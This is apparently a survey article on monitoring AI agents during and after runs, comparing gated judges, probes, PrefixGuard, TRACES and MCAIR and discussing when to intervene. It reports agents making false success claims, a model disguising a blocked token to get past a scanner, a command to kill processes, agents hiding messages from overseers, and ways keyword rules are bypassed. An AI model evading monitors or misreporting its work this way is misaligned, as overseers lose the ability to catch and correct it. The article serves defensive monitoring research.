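| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than the judge that read everything. At current prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including the discount for cached tokens and the higher price for output, it would cost about 67% less.

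Making fewer calls doesn't always save money. Before tuning, the gate skipped almost a fifth of the calls, but full-price input tokens rose from 24,800 to 26,300 per run, while cached tokens fell from 21,100 to 6,400. The calls may have had less text in common, which would reduce the benefit of caching.

The judge that read every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed, but missed three that the tuned system caught. In five of the ten, the gate skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by element number without the button's text, so the gate had no information to judge them by. The other three were a software package upgrade, a Python call that matched none of the gate's keywords, and a final report that no rule covered.

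In the other five, the judge read the relevant action but gave a milder verdict or didn't reach three suspicious verdicts. A judge that reads fewer actions has fewer chances to reach three. If only a malicious verdict could flag a run, recall would be 61.7% for the full judge and 63.0% for the gated one. The loss of recall therefore seems to come mostly from combining the gate with a three-verdict rule suited to a judge that reads every action. Requiring fewer than three might recover some of the lost recall, at the risk of more false alarms.

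Rules that match text are also easy to get around, which is one of the paper's own objections to guardrails made only of rules. If a rule matches the shell's delete command, an agent can delete a directory through a Python function instead, and the judge won't read that step.

Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the judge's requests, and the framework counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 came only from a refusal, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the refusal depended on the word "silently" in a request to take screenshots every few seconds. Fourteen of the refusals were on harmful runs and one was on a safe run. But a developer doesn't control the filter, and Anthropic could change it at any time.

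The low false alarm rate, 4 alarms on the test set's 68 harmless runs, is also uncertain. On a separate set that Zhang and colleagues had held back from tuning, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), twice as many as before tuning. Some of these runs received several suspicious verdicts in a row, and the rule of three raised five of the eight alarms. The higher rate is surprising because most tasks in that set had also appeared in the tuning data, with different agents, while every task in the test set was new. Together, the two sets give 12 false alarms in 101 runs, and that 12% is probably a safer estimate than either set's rate alone.

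Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks on two small multi-agent systems. With or without the gate, the judge caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of the 20 harmless runs, and the gate saved 82% and 86% of the tokens. Most of the savings came from the harmless runs, which contained no legitimate sensitive operations, so the gate selected almost nothing from them. If a company's agents routinely delete files and move data, the gate will send far more to the judge.

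### A monitor that carries a few numbers

PrefixGuard, the monitor that Huang and colleagues built to forecast failure, checks every step without any language model. It keeps a summary of the run so far, as a streaming judge does, but the summary is only 16 or 32 numbers long. At each step it does the following:

1. A fixed program turns the step into a record with fields such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status.
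2. The monitor converts the record into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words.
3. A small network sorts the record into a mixture of 16 or 32 event categories, which it learned during training.
4. A recurrent network combines the event with the numbers carried over from the previous step and outputs a risk of failure.

In symbols, the last operation is

hₜ = GRU(eventₜ, hₜ₋₁)

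riskₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where h is the carried summary, GRU (gated recurrent unit) is the type of network, and w and b are learned weights. The summary never grows, so checking step 400 takes no more work than checking step 4. A language model is necessary only once per benchmark, to decide which parts of the log go into which field.

Nobody has to label individual steps. Huang and colleagues derive a label for every prefix from the run's final outcome. For a run of T steps and a warning horizon H, the prefix that ends at step t gets

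label = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0

With H = 3, the last four prefixes of a failed run count as positive. With an infinite horizon, all of its prefixes do.

They trained the monitor separately on four benchmarks, with between 6,047 and 34,397 recorded runs in each. Training took at most about five minutes on three of them and up to about two hours on the largest. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration on whole successful runs, with a limit of 10% on false alarms. Averaged over all horizons, recall ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. Here are the shortest and longest horizons for each benchmark, where the lead is the share of the run still to come at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs:

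| Benchmark | Horizon | Recall | False alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| | Infinite | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| | Infinite | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| | Infinite | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
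| | Infinite | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

With a three-step horizon, recall on τ²-Bench is near-perfect, but the alarm comes when only about a sixth of the run is left, which makes that recall less useful. On WebArena, where runs average nine steps, the three-step horizon leaves less than one step on average after the alarm. The infinite horizon is clearly better for a developer who wants to save the rest of a failing run, even where it misses a few more failures.

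The monitor may perform worse on new tasks than it did in the test. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, with almost 400 runs per task. The monitor could learn which tasks agents usually fail and raise an alarm when it recognises one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. This may not be a problem for a developer whose agent does the same few jobs every day.

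The recurrent network also gave no advantage in 15 of 24 settings, where a simpler network that averages all the step records so far and ignores their order ranked prefixes as well or better. The event categories reduce accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average, but Huang and colleagues include them to make it possible to draw a diagram that a person can follow.

The diagram is a finite automaton, a set of states with arrows between them, and each state has an estimated risk. Each run follows a path through these states. In the example of the customer whose phone can't send picture messages, the failed run reaches a state with a risk of 0.965 at step 13, where the alarm goes off. The state has no meaning on its own, so the operator has to look up what the agent was doing at that step.

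A hand-written rule can make the diagram more informative. One state had an estimated risk of 0.138 overall. Huang and colleagues split it using the rule that an agent must look something up between two changes to the customer's data. The estimated risk was 0.098 for runs that had followed the rule and were ready for another change, 0.158 for runs that still had to look something up, and 0.308 for runs that had broken the rule.

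### Why the language model forecast so badly

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the general-purpose model that did poorly at forecasting failure within three steps, judged 200 prefixes from each benchmark. The table compares its areas under the precision–recall curve with PrefixGuard's. A monitor that guessed at random would score about the share of prefixes that are positive:

| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
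|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| PrefixGuard | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, the model did about as well as chance. A sample of 200 prefixes from these benchmarks would contain only about 14 to 17 positive ones, so the model's exact scores are unreliable, but the gap between it and PrefixGuard is too large to be sampling error.

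The question is a poor test of whether a language model can recognise trouble. Suppose the clean-up agent deletes the directory at step 12 and the run fails at step 40. With a three-step horizon, the right answer is "no" for every prefix up to step 36. A judge that notices the deletion at once and reports high risk from then on is marked wrong on 25 consecutive prefixes, from step 12 to step 36.

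PrefixGuard was trained on thousands of runs from the same agents and tasks, so it could learn how long runs usually last and what agents do just before they stop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had only written instructions, which explained the three-step rule but gave no examples. Comparing the two at the infinite horizon would be fairer, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro would only have to predict whether the run fails. PrefixGuard would still have the advantage of training on the same tasks.

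### Stopping doomed runs from the inside

A language model already computes activations as it processes text. A probe multiplies some of them by learned weights and adds up the results, which takes almost no computation compared with running the model. The developer needs access to those activations, though, and most companies that use a commercial model through its provider don't have it.

Ruan and colleagues stop runs early to save tokens, using probes that can predict failure from the first round. At the end of each of the first six rounds, a probe scores the agent's activations, and the system aborts the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. The user chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded must survive all six checks. Ruan and colleagues call this share "recall", but it isn't the share of bad runs flagged.

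When checks are repeated, the total loss depends on how often they stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore try 46,656 combinations of limits for the six rounds on a separate set of runs, to find the one that saves the most tokens while keeping enough successes, with a margin of two percentage points.

They tested three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game played in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the tokens saved by the best and worst model on each:

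| | Keep 90% of successes | Keep 95% | Keep 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |

Skipping a random tenth of the runs would save only about 10% of the tokens, so the probes are clearly better than chance at picking which runs to skip. In the best case, the agent uses 39.8% of the tokens to get 90% of the successes, so each success takes 56% fewer tokens. In the worst case, each success takes 16% fewer. Whether the saving is worth losing one success in ten depends on how much the user values a success, and it probably isn't for a company whose customers are waiting for an answer.

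A user who wants a guarantee also needs enough successful runs to check the system on. If the true survival rate were only ρ, all n successful runs in a new sample would survive with probability ρⁿ. To rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence, this probability can be at most 5%:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log ρ

A 98% guarantee therefore requires at least 149 successful runs, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 299, even if the system stops none of them.

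Ruan and colleagues score runs only with probes trained on other tasks, which is a stricter test than PrefixGuard's. But their largest agent has 7 billion parameters, and their runs last at most 20 rounds. In the first round, a monitor that used only the agent's visible behaviour did barely better than chance. It became useful around rounds three and four, when more than a third of the runs had already finished. In runs of several hundred steps, the same delay would matter much less, and a monitor without access to activations might do nearly as well as a probe.

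### Catching a false report

*MCAIR* also uses a probe on the agent's own activations, but to detect final reports that claim success when the run doesn't support the claim. In some of its tasks, the agent has to answer questions about a file that it can't open. The agent is faithful if it admits this, and unfaithful if it guesses the contents and presents the guess as what the file says. The probe combines activations from the first step, the two or three most recent steps and the current one.

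The paper compares the probe with two judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, which read varying amounts of the run. For each agent, the table gives the better judge's best result on each measure:

| Agent | F1, best judge | F1, probe | ROC-AUC, best judge | ROC-AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.734 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.702 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.934 |

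Both judges are well behind current models, and neither was trained on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that a probe beats a good judge.

The probe could also raise its scores by detecting whether a task was impossible, without judging the report. All the unfaithful runs come from tasks that the researchers made impossible, while 63% of the faithful ones come from separate tasks in which every tool worked. A monitor that simply flagged every run on an impossible task, including those with an honest report, would have an F1 of 0.69 and a ROC-AUC of about 0.82 over the whole dataset. The probe does better than that, so it has probably learned something about the report too, but its margin over this simple monitor is smaller than its raw scores suggest.

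The same caution applies to early warnings. The probe's average risk was higher in unfaithful runs well before the final report, but the agent hadn't claimed anything by then, and the probe may have been reacting to a broken tool.

*MCAIR* then uses the probe to correct the agent. When the risk passes 0.5, the agent has to review whether it has evidence for its progress and whether it must disclose another source. This can happen up to three times in a run, and a similar check follows before the agent delivers its final report. The table shows the share of reports that were unfaithful:

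| Instructions to the agent | Qwen3-8B | With correction | Gemma3-12B | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Report failures honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average reduction is 40.6 percentage points (written as "40.6%" in the abstract), or about 70% in relative terms. For Qwen3-8B, the instruction to be honest produced more than half of the improvement alone, without a probe.

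These comparisons don't include an agent that gets the same review questions at fixed times, so it's hard to tell how much the probe contributes. The starting rates are also so high that they presumably come from the impossible tasks alone. If so, they don't show how often the reviews disrupt an agent working honestly.

In a further test on Gemma3-12B, 17.2% of reports were unfaithful with the full method, 30.7% without the reviews during the run, and 35.7% without the check of the final report. The final check seems to help at least as much as the earlier reviews in preventing unfaithful reports, perhaps because a false report does no harm until someone reads it.

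### Borrowing another model's activations

In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) have a second, open model read the text of the run, and their monitor uses that model's activations instead of the agent's. This works for any agent with a readable log. It takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the second model, which has 4 or 8 billion parameters, must process all the text.

The monitor compares each step's activations with eight patterns that it learned from earlier runs, and a recurrent network tracks how the matches change over time. For training, people label only the whole run as safe or unsafe. In a safe run, training pushes the risk down at every step. In an unsafe run, it pushes the risk up, but step t of T gets the weight

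w = [(t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ)]^γ, or 0 if t/T is below ρ

where ρ and γ are settings. If ρ were 0.5, the first half of an unsafe run would have no weight, so the monitor wouldn't have to call it unsafe before there is any evidence.

On ATBench, a collection of 1,000 simulated agent runs, the version with the 8-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 85.5% and a recall of 91.9% at the end of the run. These and the other published percentages fit a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs, which gives the following counts:

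| | Unsafe runs flagged, out of 99 | Safe runs flagged, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last step | 41 | 13 |
| At the last step | 91 | 21 |

At least 50 of the 91 detections therefore came only at the last step, no earlier than a post-hoc judge's verdict. The false alarm rate is also high, at 21%. If one run in 20 were unsafe, fewer than one in five final alarms would be correct.

The monitor's early scores are more informative than these alarms suggest. Li and colleagues measured ROC-AUC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. It averaged 0.78 with the larger model and 0.82 with the smaller one, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. Lowering the threshold would produce more early alarms but would also flag more safe runs.

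They also tried labelling every prefix of an unsafe run as unsafe, as PrefixGuard does for failed runs when its horizon is infinite. The monitor then caught 87% of unsafe runs early, but only 57% of its early alarms were right, compared with 76% for the standard version. Its average ROC-AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, so a threshold set on whole safe runs, like PrefixGuard's, might have prevented many of these false alarms.

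To help people understand the monitor, Li and colleagues read the steps that matched each pattern most strongly and described what they had in common. In each of the four patterns most closely linked to unsafe runs, a tool returns irrelevant or unreliable material and the agent carries on anyway. For one of these patterns, 97% of the strongest matches came from unsafe runs. The link could be a real warning sign, or it could result from how the benchmark simulates tools.

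The patterns contribute little to the monitor's early warnings. A version that used only the patterns had an average early ROC-AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for one that used only the raw activations. So an operator who reads a pattern's description learns only a small part of why the alarm went off.

### What each monitor needs

These monitors look for different faults on different data, so their scores can't show which is best. A developer's choice will depend more on what each one requires:

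| Monitor | Looks for | Labels for training | Activations | For a new agent | Reasons a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue gate and judge | Harmful actions | Harmful or harmless, for 80 runs | None | New rules if it uses new kinds of action | The judge's explanation, with the records it cites |
| PrefixGuard | Task failure | Final outcomes of thousands of runs | None | Probably new training, since nobody has tested it on unseen agents | A path through a diagram |
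| TRACES | Unsafe runs | Safe or unsafe, for about 600 runs on ATBench | A second model's | Possibly none | Descriptions of eight patterns |
| MCAIR | False claims of success | About 1,000 runs per model, with human labels for the final reports of impossible tasks | The agent's own | New training for each model | None, only a risk score |
| Early-abort probes | Task failure | Outcomes of 800 runs per model and environment | The agent's own | New training for each model | None, only a risk score |

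Final outcomes are the easiest labels to collect if a program can check them, such as when a coding agent has to pass a set of tests. For most office work no such program exists, so someone has to decide whether each run succeeded. Labels for harm are harder to collect because harmful runs are rare, and a developer may have to stage them.

Retraining matters most for probes that read the agent's own activations, because a new version of the model represents the same text with different numbers. The developer then has to collect runs and train the probe again. A change in the instructions affects these probes less. *MCAIR*'s probe kept a ROC-AUC of around 0.90 or higher in nearly all tests with a prompt style absent from its training data. The monitor in *TRACES* can stay the same when the agent's model changes, as long as the new agent behaves similarly. After training on ATBench, it still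 worked on a second benchmark, though its early scores separated safe and unsafe runs less well than when it was trained on the second benchmark.

Only the Purdue framework explains a particular alarm in plain language, because it still uses an LLM judge. The explanation matters when a person has to decide within minutes whether to let an agent continue. An operator who sees only a risk of 0.9 knows to check the run but not which part of it.

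A small monitor can also select which runs a judge reads. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs like the clean-up agent's, 10 of which will fail, and a monitor that performs as PrefixGuard did on TerminalBench with an infinite horizon. The monitor would flag about 9 of the failing runs and 108 of the good ones. A judge could then read each of these 117 runs once, at the first alarm, instead of checking 40,000 steps. It could dismiss many of the false alarms and explain the rest. The judge would not see the remaining failure. It would also not see a run in which the agent completes its task by doing something forbidden, unless that run resembled a failure.

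## What to do with an alarm, and whether intervening helps

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm as the clean-up agent is about to delete the directory at step 12. The developer has five main ways to respond. They differ in how soon the verdict has to arrive and in what a false alarm costs:

| Response | When the verdict must arrive | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Before the command runs, usually within seconds | One refused command and another attempt |
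| Pause for a person | Before the command runs, but the person can then take minutes or hours | The wait and the person's attention |
| Correct the agent and let it continue | Within a few steps, while the mistake is easy to fix | Possible confusion of an agent that was doing well |
| Restore an earlier state | Before the backup disappears, which is step 26 in the example with the nightly snapshot | All the work since the backup |
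| End the run | Before the agent does more harm or spends more money | The whole run |

### Making the agent wait

The first two responses need a blocking check to stop the deletion itself. If the judge takes five seconds per verdict, blocking every step would add 200 seconds to the 40-step run, but blocking only four steps selected by a gate would add 20 seconds. An asynchronous judge adds no delay, but an agent that acts every 1.5 seconds takes about three more actions before the verdict on the first action arrives.

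The *Wink* system checks coding agents asynchronously and gives them advice when it detects misbehaviour. According to *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, this design reduces delays, but a severe mistake can become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes. A developer can combine blocking and asynchronous checks in one run, for example by making the agent wait for a check before deletions and payments and checking everything else asynchronously.

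### A rule for choosing the response

The earlier comparison for errors that an agent might repair applies to any alarm. If p is the chance that the alarm is true, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C the harm done by disrupting a good run, intervening is better than doing nothing when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (H + C).

StepShield's judge gave alerts that were true about 60% of the time when 8.1% of runs were rogue. Suppose it objects to the delete command. If the alarm is true, the deletion will take an hour to repair, and someone will have to redo the agent's task whatever happens. A person needs ten minutes to examine the command, while ending a good run would waste two hours of work. In minutes:

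| | Pause for a person | End the run |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 0.6 × 60 = 36 | 0.6 × 60 = 36 |
| Expected cost of a false alarm | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 120 = 48 |
| Lowest p that justifies the response | 14% | 67% |

The alarm justifies pausing the run but not terminating it. The pause also takes ten minutes when the alarm is true, which lowers its expected benefit to 30 minutes, but the conclusion stays the same.

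If the deletion would take ten hours to repair, ending the run would be better than doing nothing. Pausing would be better still, provided the person recognises at least nine in ten real dangers. The rule also assumes that the response works, so H has to be the harm the response actually prevents, which can be much less than the harm at stake.

### When interventions made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that could interrupt them. The monitor, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted failure at each step. Its ROC-AUC on held-out tasks was 0.94, though the 1,372 steps in that test came from only 21 tasks.

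When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. In some tests, it undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In others, it let the action stand and added a warning that failure was likely. It could do this up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with raw and with recalibrated predictions, which gives four versions. The table shows the success rate without the monitor, followed by the range across the four versions:

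| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no version improved any agent, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it nearly always failed unaided. Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention did harm on ALFWorld, but their results show small losses for the other two agents.

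On HotPotQA, every lost success the researchers traced came from an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After the intervention undid that answer, the agent often abandoned it and began an unnecessary search, which set off more alarms. They recommend not intervening before the third step.

The timing of the interventions made surprisingly little difference. Qwen answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly when nobody interrupted it, 51% when the monitor decided when to intervene, and 49% when the system intervened at random steps at the same rate. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the interruption itself.

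More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model explained the problem in place of the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without interventions, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Testing a response before using it

Vasudev and colleagues calculate the net effect from three rates. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent fails unaided, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils:

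change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

The intervention helps if f is greater than d / (r + d). The formula just subtracts spoiled runs from rescued ones, so it always shows correctly whether the intervention helped or hurt on the runs used to calculate it. It must also predict what will happen on new tasks to be useful for deciding whether to deploy a monitor.

They propose estimating the rates by running 50 to 100 pilot tasks with and without the intervention. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the pilot gave f = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. Because f was above the resulting threshold of 82%, the pilot predicted a gain. The full test confirmed this, but no gain in it was as large as the pilot's 4.7 points.

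The published percentages are consistent with three rounds of 50 tasks, with 16 successes in total, 9 of which the intervention spoiled. With so few successes, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. A larger pilot is needed if the agent rarely succeeds, because d is then uncertain, or if it rarely fails, because r is then uncertain. Vasudev and colleagues tested the pilot's predictions only on ALFWorld and think its rates are unlikely to carry over to other kinds of task.

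They also estimated how much a perfect monitor could achieve on HotPotQA. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always choosing the better one raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. A post-hoc judge could make that choice, though no real judge chooses perfectly. Running the agent twice also doubles its cost, and choosing the better run afterwards can't undo harm from either one.

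### Failures that need different responses

Even an accurate alarm may not show which response will work. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure in coding agents. If the problem is too hard for any available model, the developer should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one may succeed. Retrying with the same model makes sense only if it can usually solve the problem and this attempt went badly.

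Shi and Assunção's monitors, which read part of a run, predicted failure with a ROC-AUC of 0.62 to 0.63. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. Adding the monitor's score to a prediction that already used the problem's difficulty and the model's identity made no measurable difference.

Of the 994 failures by the seven models studied, 45% were on problems none of the seven solved, so switching among them wouldn't have helped. But in a separate set of repeated runs, differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Retrying can therefore turn many failures into successes, if the developer can tell which runs to retry. The monitors couldn't tell, but they were simple text classifiers and a small language model. A stronger judge might do better.

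Shi and Assunção cite another system, Fail-Fast, in which restarting after an alarm raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that what appears to be the same system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% with a 5% false alarm rate. So far, stopping runs that are likely to fail seems to save money more reliably than it increases the number of tasks completed.

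Agents often correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. They fixed 55% of the errors in a collection covering browsers and desktop applications, and 33% in a second collection covering only websites. A monitor that interrupted the agent at every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself.

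Duan and colleagues recommend intervening when an agent is unlikely to recover, and they built a method to predict whether it will. They compared the predictions with what agents did when left alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much intervening would help. An agent can also fix an error too late to prevent harm, for example by correcting an address after emailing the wrong person.

### More encouraging results

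Some interventions seem to get agents back on course. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, which watches coding agents for visible problems such as repeating the same steps or departing from a plan. In one run, the agent failed several times to set up the tests, then got stuck writing and running test scripts. At step 22, LivePlan advised it to stop testing and repair the main code.

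LivePlan eliminated circling in 104 of 128 affected runs and departures from the plan in 37 of 72. In 244 cases, an agent that had failed to solve a problem unaided solved it with LivePlan, after an average of 3.7 interventions. The net gain may be smaller, because this figure leaves out any problems that agents solved unaided but failed to solve with LivePlan. Agents might also have solved some of the 244 on a second attempt without LivePlan.

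*Wink* (2026) reports a 15-day test in which half of the live traffic to a coding agent could receive corrections. In 10,554 runs with interventions, an LLM judge read up to 15 steps after each intervention and counted the agent as recovered if the same misbehaviour didn't return. This count includes agents that would have recovered without help, and Duan and colleagues' results suggest they could be a large share.

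These systems tell the agent what seems to be wrong, while the standard warning in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment said only that failure was likely. That may explain part of the difference. The tasks may also matter, since interrupting a coding agent that is stuck in a loop can do little harm. *MCAIR*'s reviews of the agent's evidence also greatly reduced false reports. Developers should probably begin with specific problems that have an obvious remedy and measure whether the remedy works for their agent.

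### Developers' checks before an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a blocking check for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A language model classifier approves or refuses riskier actions, including most shell commands, before they run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps hidden instructions in a web page from reaching it. For the clean-up agent, the classifier would receive the user's instruction that write-protected directories were off limits and the command at step 9 that removed the protection, but not a search result showing that the project still used the directory.

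A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer on each call, and a second stage reasons about the calls that the first would block. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones. That test included only 52 dangerous calls, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

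If a good run sends 40 calls to the classifier and errors are independent, a 0.4% false-positive rate gives a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be intolerable if each alarm ended the run, but instead the agent is told why the classifier refused the call and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system escalates to a person, or ends the run if no person is available.

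The auto-review mode described earlier also intervenes before an action runs. According to OpenAI, it either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it.

### Checks during the run and afterwards

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking single actions was not enough for a model that could work for very long periods. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

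OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate, but it describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect. The severity of that case depends on whether one judges it by what happened or by what the model tried to do.

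OpenAI is extending monitors that read a model's reasoning and tool use, with the goal of covering every training and evaluation workload in which the model has tools. These monitors also work during the run. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

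The default has changed since 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. But an agent that takes 1.5 seconds per action can take over 2,000 actions in an hour. This arrangement could have stopped an attack that lasted for days, but it is far too slow to prevent a single deletion. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Google DeepMind's plan for agents inside Google times each check according to the action's risk. Reviewers can read transcripts after low-risk, reversible actions and repair any damage, but high-risk actions require a check that can block them beforehand (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). The planned responses include alerts, access restrictions and the ability to shut an agent down, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

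Google DeepMind has tried after-the-fact monitoring on a million coding tasks, with people reviewing the flagged cases. Most of these cases came from agents that misunderstood the task or were too eager to finish it. The results helped Shah and Flynn's colleagues build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. This monitor can respond to problems such as accidental deletion.

The plan measures monitoring by coverage (the share of activity that the monitors read), recall and time to response. Coverage and recall multiply, so a monitor with 90% recall that reads half of all runs catches about 45% of the misbehaviour, if misbehaviour is equally common in the runs it doesn't read. A fast response helps only with the misbehaviour that the monitor catches.

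### The people who receive the alarms

Pausing for a person prevents harm only if that person notices the danger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which one request showed a clearly dangerous command.

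Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were shown, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users may be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier does better. The decline over a session is still a strong reason to send people fewer requests.

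In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of real dangers would prevent about 5 minutes of expected repairs (0.6 × 0.136 × 60), while the pause would take 10 minutes, so the alarm would no longer justify a pause. A reviewer would probably pay more attention to alarms that are right 60% of the time than the testers paid to a stream of routine requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests.

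Reviewing alarms takes a lot of time when there are many runs. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad, and uses a judge with StepShield's recall and false alarm rate. It would get about 10 true alerts and 559 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 47 hours a day. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that, when monitoring models' reasoning, detecting trouble in one trajectory is much easier than running a useful alert system across millions.

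### What still needs a finished run

Live monitors still leave much work for post-hoc review, because finding the cause of a failure often requires hindsight and many runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched old training runs and found agents that had learned to leave messages for one another in places not meant for communication. OpenAI believes this behavior grew out of training with an approved collaboration tool. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved. A monitor watching one agent could not have found either pattern.

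Developers also need finished runs to compare agents, choose the best of several attempts and work out whether a failure came from a hard problem, a weak model or a bad run. Identifying the cause of a failure takes several attempts at the same problem.

Post-hoc review also supplies examples for building and testing live monitors. Anthropic took the 52 dangerous calls in its test from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. Dangerous calls that nobody noticed are missing from the test, and the classifier may miss those more often. Reviewing a random sample of finished runs, including ones with no alarm, would help find them.

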